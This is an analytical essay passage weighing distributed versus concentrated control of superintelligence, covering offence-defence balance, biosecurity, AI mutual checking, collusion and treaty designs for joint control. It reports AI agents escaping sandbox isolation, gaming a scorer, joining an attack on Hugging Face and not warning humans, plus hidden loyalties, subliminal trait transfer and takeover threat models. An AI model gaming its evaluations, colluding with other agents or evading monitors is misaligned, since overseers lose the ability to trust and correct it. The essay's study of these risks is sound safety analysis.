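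He also points out that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings, including what people have already invented. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. Measles killed perhaps a quarter of the people of Fiji in 1875, when almost nobody there had immunity, but an outbreak in a vaccinated country does little harm.

This suggests a case for faster progress. Suppose an urn holds two balls, a black one that represents a danger and another that represents its antidote. People who draw one ball at a time have a 50% chance of drawing the black ball first, but they are safe if they draw both together. If every danger has an antidote, broad and rapid research might shorten the time people spend unprotected.

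But an idea for an antidote protects nobody until people have made the antidote and distributed it, and superintelligence would speed up research far more easily than distribution. Suppose the idea arrives ten years after the danger, and distribution takes another two. Research that went ten times as fast would cut the unprotected period from 12 years to three. But if new dangers also arrived ten times as often, once a year instead of once a decade, the average number of dangers without a distributed antidote at any time would rise from 1.2 to three. If the number of dangers were limited, faster research would still reduce the total exposure, because civilisation would get through them sooner, provided it survived the years when more of them overlapped.

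### Equal tools, unequal tasks

Defenders with the same systems as attackers still have a different task, which may cost more. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to counter each dollar an attacker spends. If stopping a $1,000 attack costs $1 million, the attacker has a thousandfold advantage. An AI system that made both ten times cheaper would leave the ratio unchanged, but many more people could afford the attack.

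The ratio can also change as both sides spend more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a model of zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't. If a program contains *V* flaws, and the attacker finds a share *a* of them at random while the defender independently finds and repairs a share *d*, the attacker is left with *Va*(1 − *d*) usable flaws on average. When both sides have the same tools, *a* equals *d*.

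Their model has one attacker. If *k* attackers search independently, together they will hold *V*(1 − *d*)(1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*) usable flaws. The table gives the results for a program with 100 flaws.

| Share of flaws each party finds | Usable flaws, one attacker | Ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 59 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |

Better tools on both sides help a single attacker at first, because the two sides find different flaws. Further improvements help the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an army can fill the gaps in its line once it is large enough. The last column, which matters most for wide distribution, shows that ten attackers with weak tools find many more usable flaws than one, but with excellent tools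 they find hardly any more, because few flaws remain.

In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and programmers add no new flaws. If attacker and defender used the same AI, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. A defender would therefore be safer against a million people using the same AI than against one rival using a very different one. New flaws help the attacker, and AI may add them because it can write new programs quickly as well as check old ones.

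Not every kind of attack follows this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Large laboratories can usually protect people by having better models than attackers. But if progress levels off and attackers catch up, safety depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

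*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including the temptation to attack, the amount of damage and the difficulty of the work. It says that finding ways to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than asking which side has the advantage. This is sensible advice for a government that already has to live with a technology. But somebody deciding whether to publish a superintelligence's weights still has to ask which side would have the advantage, because publishing them could be disastrous if it were the attackers.

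### Repairing software

Giving defenders the same systems as attackers helps most in software, where a programmer can write a repair once and send it to a billion machines within hours. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers. An army gains much less by publishing a map of its minefields, but software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and outsiders who see them can help fix them.

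AI systems can already do some of this work. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. The competing systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them.

Attackers use such tools too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. It sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets. Anthropic could detect the campaign and close the accounts only because the attackers were using its service.

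A security patch protects only the people who install it. Microsoft released one for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry program used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to turn patients away. Defenders already had the patch, but many had not installed it on their old machines. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) therefore doubts that companies will gain from defensive AI unless they invest in it. Without that investment, even an attacker with a small budget will beat them, whatever tools are available.

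The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defensive research can help attackers, since they can also use a tool that detects flaws to find where to attack. One answer is to give defenders the tool first, as Anthropic does with Mythos and as Zuckerberg has proposed doing with the government.

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders repair their machines. Suppose a million machines share a flaw on the day a new closed model finds it, and an open model can find it six months later, roughly the current lag in cyber skills. If owners repair half of the remaining machines each month, about 16,000 will still be vulnerable after six months. If it takes six months to repair half of them, as it might in hospitals and factories with old equipment, 500,000 will still be vulnerable.

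Giving defenders early access protects people because attackers don't yet have the same systems, so it only partly supports the case for spreading those systems. Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender, and that decision is a form of power. They would likely include a bank but might leave out a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies rely on, even though a flaw in that program could expose all of them.

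A superintelligence might eventually remove the need for a head start by writing software with provable properties. In 2009 researchers in Australia published a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, did what its specification required. The program had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took years. If machines could do the same for ordinary software, defenders might get close to the bottom row of the table. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, so it wouldn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

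### Slower defences in biology

Defenders can't vaccinate everyone overnight, even if they can design a vaccine quickly. Chinese scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain gave the first authorised dose of any fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December. Testing, manufacture and approval took nearly all of those eleven months, so a system that could design the vaccine in a minute would have saved almost no time.

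Sotos lists what has to happen in time to stop a biological attack: somebody must detect it, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and get them to people. Governments must also decide to act, and the public must cooperate. Even if superintelligence cut this whole process from eleven months to two, an outbreak that doubles every three days could grow from one undetected case to about a million before the first injection. The next attack may need a different remedy.

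The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. But an attacker has to work with living material, and written instructions may not be enough for that. The best evidence on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

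Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants had no teacher or written procedure for their five tasks, which resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

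Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the other 76 participants (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. AI users had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Among the tasks, the clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of AI users succeeded compared with 55% of the others, though even that could have been chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of their models fell during the study.

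Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. That is good news about mid-2025 models, but only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If *p* in the earlier calculation were 2.6 times as high, the yearly risk from a million users would rise from 9.5% to 23%.

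The trial also studied beginners, so it provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist with bad intentions. The models often gave wrong answers on the most technical design task, but later models may make fewer mistakes. Much of the remaining difficulty lay in hands-on laboratory skills. A superintelligence that could watch through a camera and correct each mistake, or direct a laboratory robot, might remove that difficulty too.

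Some measures would make an attack harder without relying on a cure. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people wouldn't own the machines that make it. This would work even if everybody had a superintelligent adviser, as long as the adviser couldn't show them how to do without the companies. Controls on enriched uranium limit nuclear weapons in the same way.

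### Favouring defensive technology

Buterin wants to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that make defence easier, especially those that don't depend on a large central authority. In a 2023 essay he called this programme "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He gives Switzerland as an example of how easy defence can affect politics. He thinks its mountains helped it stay free and decentralised by making invasion difficult while trade remained easy.

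In biology, the most useful defences would work against diseases that nobody has seen yet. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If filtered air, better masks and early detection together cut transmission by 70%, each person would infect only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would shrink. These measures would be ready on the first day, unlike a vaccine. But if an attacker released a pathogen that spread from each person to six others, the same measures would only reduce this to 1.8, and the outbreak would grow. Stopping it would require cutting transmission by more than 83%.

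Someone also has to pay for these defences before an attack. An office owner who installs air filters pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people whom the staff would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Markets therefore supply too little of this protection. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, likes much of Buterin's programme but says it doesn't explain how to make safety more profitable. He notes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world might be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Subsidies, building codes or taxes on dangerous technologies could help, but these all need a government.

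Nielsen also finds it hard to say which technologies are defensive. Many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. A group could harm people by withholding a vaccine, but that wouldn't make the vaccine an offensive weapon. It may be easier to judge particular uses than whole technologies. Air filters are close to purely defensive, while research on how viruses escape immunity could help attackers or defenders.

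His most serious objection is that recipes for ruin may exist. He thinks Buterin's programme is very sensible if there are none. But if there are some, and they are too simple to control once people know them, the only workable protection may be never to learn them. That would be very hard if everyone had a superintelligence, because any user could ask it to look for one. Every copy would have to keep refusing, and the systems' makers would have to recognise the dangerous line of research without following it far enough to find the recipe.

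Buterin doubts that defensive technology is enough once superintelligence arrives, but he sees little public support for the alternative of a single controller. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years for it. The polls named different companies, governments and international bodies, and most voters chose the delay in all nine. Nielsen remarks that followers of an Ethereum founder are not a representative sample. Still, a delay would help defenders more than most attackers, because refitting buildings and replacing old hospital computers takes years, and a person who wants to use a superintelligence as a weapon can't do so until it exists.

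## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

In the cases discussed so far, the systems obey someone, whether a holder who wants to disable a rival or a user who wants a pathogen. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would obey anyone. If one of seven holders lost control of its system, the other six would still have theirs, and many advocates of distribution count on those six to notice the problem and deal with it. A singleton that lost control of its system would have no other system of comparable strength to use against it.

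The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which also promotes grants from the non-profit Foresight Institute, argues that a deceptive system is more likely to fool one organisation than a whole ecosystem, where far more people would test it. The public has often found faults in released models that the developers' own testers missed. The essay concedes that a world of many systems would always face the risk that one of them tries to take over.

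### What the checkers need

Finding a bad system helps only if the others have the resources to stop it. Suppose they must spend *r* dollars to counter each dollar the bad systems spend on attack. If the bad systems have a share *x* of the world's resources, the rest can contain them only while *x* is below 1/(1 + *r*). That limit is 50% when defence costs the same as attack, 10% when it costs nine times as much, and about 0.1% when it costs a thousand times as much. Human societies cope with a fair number of dangerous people because each of them has a tiny share of the resources and most of what they can do costs little to stop.

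The reliable systems therefore need to be a large majority, at least by resources. Their faults also need to differ, or they will all miss the same things. And they must not side with the system they are supposed to check.

### Blind spots in common

Suppose five AI systems from different companies inspect a new model for a hidden loyalty, and each would miss it one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss about one hidden loyalty in 3,000. Now suppose the five share a blind spot that hides one loyalty in ten. Each still misses one in five overall, but all five together now miss about 10%. Adding another hundred inspectors with the same blind spot would not reduce that figure.

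Today's models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models guessing at random among them would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This suggests that models from seven companies would not give seven independent opinions. It doesn't prove that they would also overlook the same hidden aim, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

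Distillation could make this worse, since a follower that trains on a leader's output may pick up the leader's faults as well as its skills. Alex Cloud and colleagues tested an extreme version in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate long lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. This worked only when both models had started from the same base model, so companies that build their own base models may be less exposed to the problem.

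Holders could deliberately train their systems on different data with different methods. But they would lose some of the benefits of copying whatever works best, and a weaker holder might need those benefits to keep up.

### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises, each in its own sandbox to keep it isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff worked inside OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research.

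*Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, a TechCentral.ie article, quotes Ben Bernstein, a security manager who traced the incident to roughly 200 exercises that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. They split up the work, with one agent sending out hundreds of assignments and some recipients passing parts of theirs on to others.

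In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the agents often helped with projects that did nothing for their own exercises, and that some ended their runs early so the rest could learn from what happened. An economist might have expected free-riding, because each agent had its own exercise to pass. Cotra, who was one of the investigators, considers the incident far more severe than any misalignment that developers had previously made public. Her fellow investigator Ryan Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary with the same title as METR's report, that the agents went to great lengths to fool the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

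None of the 1,200 agents seems to have warned a human. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, reports that three considered it and that METR found no evidence that any tried. The agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so their choices were far from independent. If they had been independent, and each had even a 1% chance of trying, the chance that none would try would have been about one in 170,000.

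That is also why the incident is weak evidence about agents with different owners. According to Greenblatt, an unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for roughly 5%. All the agents also faced the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one would probably work for the others. A bank's agent and a thief's agent, by contrast, would have incompatible goals, and the bank's agent would do its job well by exposing the thief's. In this incident, Hugging Face, a separate company with its own reasons to investigate, locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, though most had already stopped by then.

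The incident does count against relying on isolation, since OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate. It also shows that two different models can work together without being asked. To find out whether Anthropic's agents would join OpenAI's in cheating, someone would have to put both in the same test and give them a reason to cheat.

Pricing software provides a little evidence about AI systems with separate owners. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which algorithms that set prices for competing sellers learned to keep those prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Each algorithm learned from the market alone that undercutting the others wasn't profitable.

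### A market with gates

Tomašev and his co-authors expect agents to collude, and much of *Distributional AGI Safety* is a plan for making collusion harder. They describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of limited agents that pass work to one another. How soon it could appear depends partly on how easily agents can be connected. If it takes a programmer a week to connect one company's agent to another's, few companies will bother. Common protocols, which let agents find each other and exchange tasks automatically, remove most of that work. The network's ability might then grow slowly, or it might jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that divides up jobs and assigns them. The network could also hire people for tasks its agents couldn't do, such as a laboratory test, while the agents continued to set the goals.

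They would confine such agents to a sandbox economy, a market that connects to the internet, banks and power grids only through monitored gates. Suppose a company wants its agent to extract figures from documents in this market. It registers the agent under a cryptographic identity tied to the company's legal name, which also covers any agents this one creates. The agent gets access only to the documents its role requires, and a ledger that nobody can alter records what it does. When it finishes a job, an AI judge supplied by an independent body compares the result with the contract, and the contract releases the payment only if the judge approves.

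Reputation gives the agent a reason to behave. Agents with good records get access to more of the market, and the market quickly blocks those that breach trust. For risky jobs the agent must also deposit a bond, which it loses if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating would gain it $10,000 and auditors catch one cheat in five, the bond has to be more than $50,000 to deter it. Bonds of that size favour rich owners. They also wouldn't deter an agent that expected to end up in control of the whole market.

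Circuit breakers deal with events that happen too fast for auditors. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly. In the agents' market, the triggers might be a surge in transactions, a group of agents hoarding computing power, or agents inventing new tools unusually fast. The breakers would first slow those agents down or charge them more for each transaction, and as a last resort would pause everything nonessential until people understood what had happened. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the exact thresholds secret, because clever agents would otherwise stay just below them.

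The July incident shows how hard the human part of this would be. Reading those 70,000 messages at one a minute would take a person about 146 eight-hour days. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The DeepMind plan also relies on AI judges and monitors, and it describes its layers of defence as robust only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently stopped nine failures in ten, only one in 10,000 would get through all four, but that could be closer to one in ten if the judges, monitors and traders all ran on the same model.

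A safe agent might also be slower and more expensive than a careless one and so lose business to it. The authors hope customers will pay extra for certified agents, but an owner with open weights and private hardware could stay out of the market altogether. The plan is most convincing for ordinary commerce, where owners want access to customers and have assets to lose. The authors acknowledge that much of the plan doesn't exist yet. Whoever ran its central directory and its brakes would themselves have considerable power.

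### Is a distributed superintelligence already here?

Tomašev and colleagues treat a superintelligent network as something that might emerge, but RAND has published a paper whose author thinks one already exists. The author argues that AI gets much of its power from machine qualities such as speed, memory and easy copying, which amplify fairly ordinary intelligence. Together, millions of models and agents can do things no single model can, which the author calls a dispersed and dangerous form of superintelligence.

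A hospital can also do things that no single doctor can, but that doesn't make it far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The RAND author describes something real but gives it a name that usually means more. To justify that name for today's agents, someone would have to show that groups of them routinely outperform the best human experts across many fields. Whatever they are called, most of these models and agents are outside the leading laboratories, so rules written only for those laboratories will miss them.

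Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, uses the word "superintelligence" even more broadly. In a November 2025 talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies and religions are superintelligences because they can do what people cannot do alone. By that definition, people have lived among many superintelligences for thousands of years, which seems encouraging for the idea of sharing control among many groups.

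But the systems in Weyl's examples depend on people. After the Second World War, Japanese factories told line workers selected facts about the wider production process, and the workers used them to improve their own step. Workers can also complain, strike or leave. Weyl says that digital systems become dangerous when designers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that keeps them stable. A church or a company needs enough people who are willing to take part, but a network of machines might not.

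### Copying a rogue's strategy

Even if the reliable systems expose a bad one, they may be unable to shut it down and would then have to compete with it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers when they could keep up with it. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in some board games, such as Hex, has no winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too.

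Christiano's version is about influence over the long-run future. He assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with people's) uses to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent strategy and gain about as much. Suppose such an AI starts with 1% of the world's resources, and people divide the remaining 99% among 99 equal groups. If every group can do whatever the AI does, the AI should end up with about 1% of the influence, and people with about 99%.

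He offers this as an assumption to use in other arguments and discusses at length how it could fail. Most obviously, people might not learn how to build AI systems that seek influence on their behalf. Or they might learn, but such systems might grow more slowly than the rogue. If the rogue doubled its resources every 12 months and everyone else doubled theirs every 15, it would go from 1% to half of the total in about 33 years.

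People may also care less about the distant future than the AI does. If the AI invested everything in long-run influence and people invested a fifth of their resources, the AI's share would be nearly 5% instead of 1%. Christiano thinks this would give it a one-time advantage rather than a growing one. In the comments on the post, he says he is particularly worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

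Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objects there that an AI which defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replies that users could give a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence that they can later use as they like. Dai suspects that Christiano assumes narrow instructions when he argues that the AI is safe and broad ones when he argues that it can compete. Whatever Christiano meant, the tension seems real to me. A holder who approves every step keeps control but falls behind, and approving only the goal means trusting the system with everything else.

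Some strategies can't be copied. For example, a machine could threaten to release a lethal pathogen, but people couldn't credibly make the same threat in return because the pathogen could kill them and wouldn't harm the machine.

### Handing over the decisions

Competition can push people to approve fewer and fewer AI decisions even if no one goes rogue. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that adopt AI tools to manage their business. Companies that let the tools decide without waiting for a person are faster and win customers, so the rest do the same or go bankrupt. Eventually the companies trade mostly with one another, in ways their own boards can't understand, and use up things people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No single company causes this, and if one stopped, another would take its place.

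Mutual checking does little here because there may be no bad system to expose. Each AI might do roughly what its company wants and report honestly on all the others. The companies' owners might foresee the outcome and still be unable to stop, since any one company that slowed down would lose its business without changing the outcome.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because those institutions needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in those roles, that reason weakens. A government funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to listen to its voters, much like the governments of some oil states. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can spend money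 lobbying governments not to protect workers.

This is a forecast, and voters who notice the change early could still use their votes. Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it stayed democratic. Competition has pushed companies to use child labour and pollute rivers, until governments imposed the same limits on all of them. A law requiring a person to approve certain decisions could work the same way within one country. But no legislature governs rival states, so each would have to fear that the others' armies were giving up human approval first.

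### If nobody can control any of them

Yudkowsky and Soares would object that all of this assumes developers can control their systems. If none can, there is no reliable majority of systems to keep the rest in check, however many owners they have.

Rivalry among uncontrolled systems might still leave people some room, though Yudkowsky argued against this in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects twenty superintelligences with different aims to cooperate with one another and exclude humanity, because they could examine one another's code in ways people couldn't follow. The same ability would let Tennenholtz's programs keep their promises. European empires did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for dividing up Africa without any African representatives. But rivalry did help some weaker states. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France each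 preferred a buffer to a border with the other. To benefit in the same way, people would need to have, and keep, something the systems wanted.

How much the number of systems matters depends on how likely each one is to escape control. The table assumes that these failures are independent. The third column also assumes that one uncontrolled system is enough for disaster, while the last assumes that a majority that remains under control can always contain the rest.

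| Chance that each system escapes control | Disaster with one system | Five systems, one failure is enough | Five systems, a majority must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99.1% |

Yudkowsky and Soares believe we are in the bottom row or below it, where the columns hardly differ, so they want a ban. In the higher rows, the number of systems matters a great deal, but whether having more helps depends on whether defence is feasible. If the systems shared faults, the last column would be closer to the second, because five systems that always failed together would be no safer than one.

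Comparing figures within a row also makes distribution look better than it should, because a developer without rivals could take longer over safety. If the extra time cut its chance of failure from 10% to 2%, the single developer's 2% would compare with either 0.9% or 41% for five competing developers.

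## Can one superintelligence be placed under joint control?

A developer without rivals would have more time for safety. Supporters of joint control want that extra time without giving any one party sole control. A treaty can require the parties sharing control to agree before the system takes any high-stakes action. Cryptography and special hardware could go further and make the system unusable until enough of them agree. None of these measures would help if the system ignored all of the parties.

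### How many holders should have to agree?

Suppose seven holders share a system. Each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt and approving a harmful proposal, and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good one. If acting requires *k* votes, abuse takes *k* corrupt holders and deadlock takes 8 − *k* wrong refusals. For either kind of error, the chance that at least *j* of the seven holders make it is the sum of C(7, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(7 − *i*) for every *i* from *j* to 7, where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of seven.

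| Votes needed | Chance of abuse | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

If abuse and deadlock are equally bad, and harmful and good proposals are equally common, requiring four votes is best. Requiring five is better once abuse is more than nine times as bad as deadlock, six once it is more than 729 times as bad, and unanimity once it is more than about 59,000 times as bad. Proposals to test a vaccine and to let the system redesign itself therefore shouldn't need the same number of votes.

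Stopping the system should have a lower threshold than starting it. If any two of the seven could pause it, the chance of a needless pause would be 15%, but they would almost never fail to pause it when they should.

These figures assume that the holders go wrong independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that somebody captures all seven at once. The chance of abuse under the four-vote rule then rises from 0.27% to about 1.27%, and even unanimity can't bring it below 1%. Moving from four votes to seven would cut the chance of abuse by only about a fifth, while the chance of deadlock would still rise from 0.27% to 52%. Adding holders wouldn't bring the chance of abuse below 1% either, unless the new ones were harder to capture along with the rest.

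Thieves have already got around threshold rules in this way. In March 2022 they took about $600 million from Ronin, a network that moved cryptocurrency for an online game. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators. But the game's maker held four of the keys, and a fifth validator had let the company sign on its behalf and never cancelled the permission, so the thieves got all five signatures by breaking into one company.

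In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet also required several signatures. They had tampered with the web page where the signers checked transactions, so each signer approved what looked like a routine transfer. Groups sharing control of a superintelligence could be deceived in the same way if they all relied on the system itself to explain what they were voting on.

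### Treaties that shared a technology

Governments have designed joint institutions for powerful technologies before. Intelsat ran a global network of communications satellites, and CERN runs particle physics laboratories near Geneva. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The table compares their terms with those of an AI project that the philosopher William MacAskill proposed in January 2026.

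| | Votes | Money | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat from 1973 | In proportion to use, capped at 40% | Members invested in proportion to use | Taiwan left three months after giving notice |
| CERN | One per state | In proportion to national income | One to two years after giving notice |
| Baruch Plan | No veto over punishing violators | Never settled | Never settled, but seizing a plant would have been a violation |
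| MacAskill's project | US 52%, with two-thirds rules for major decisions | Members buy shares | No terms in the draft treaty |

MacAskill's model is Intelsat. He and Rose Hadshar studied its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from Forethought, the research organisation where he works. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly system serving only rich countries. Agreement took just two years, from August 1962 to August 1964, partly because the Americans negotiated with a small group of allies and left difficult questions for later. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent.

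Under the 1964 agreement the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it still needed support from other members, normally with another 12.5% of the votes. If the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions dropped to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the European members couldn't block such a decision forever.

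The United States gave up much of this control in the treaty that followed, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in 1973. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. If the board couldn't agree unanimously, a decision needed either at least four governors with at least two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. On a board of 20, a governor with 40% of the votes could keep the others from reaching two-thirds, but 17 other governors could still pass a decision, so the large governor needed three allies to be sure of blocking it.

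This is a clever rule for a superintelligence project too, because it gives the strongest member a lot of influence but no veto. The harder part is getting the strongest member to accept it. In the 1960s everyone expected Europe's satellite technology to improve, so the Americans gave up later influence in exchange for control over the early decisions. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse that trade if it expected its dominance in AI to grow. Even if it promised to share power later, a decisive lead would let it break that promise. The same commitment problem can lead rival states to war.

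CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each state one vote, whatever it pays. Members contribute according to national income and lose their vote if they fall too far behind on payments. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and new members need unanimous approval. CERN does no military work and has to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. An institute for AI safety research could copy nearly all of these rules, but a project that built superintelligence could not, because publishing all its results would give everyone the technology.

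Leaving a joint physics project is also less dangerous than leaving a joint superintelligence project would be. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and nobody had to worry about what it would do with its knowledge while it was out. A state that left a superintelligence project might take trained researchers, chips and perhaps a copy of the weights. A long notice period would give the other members time to move the hardware, but they would also know that a member was about to become a rival.

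The closest precedent for joint control of a superintelligence is the Baruch Plan, which failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the mines. The official report behind his plan recommended spreading the authority's plants among countries, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its territory. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union would lose its veto over punishment for violators.

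The Soviet government wanted to keep its veto and have the Americans destroy their bombs first. In December, the UN's atomic commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. Each side feared giving up its own protection before it could rely on the other. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb.

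### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill describes his plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. They would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

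Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Intelsat's members faced a similar choice between Taiwan and China. Taiwan left in December 1976, and the People's Republic of China joined in August 1977.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

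The United States and all the other founders would together have 67%, barely enough for a two-thirds majority. But companies could also buy shares, though they couldn't vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, and would reach two-thirds alone. The only real constraint would then be the requirement for six founders, which MacAskill's summary includes but the voting rules in his draft treaty leave out.

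He also wants data centres spread among the founders, with half in the United States, and kill switches that any founding country's leader can use. These measures would guard against an American takeover. If each of the nine leaders had a 10% chance of wrongly shutting the project down during a crisis, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would do so. Requiring two leaders to act would reduce this to about 23%, but a state attempting a takeover could then prevent a shutdown by winning over all but one of its opponents.

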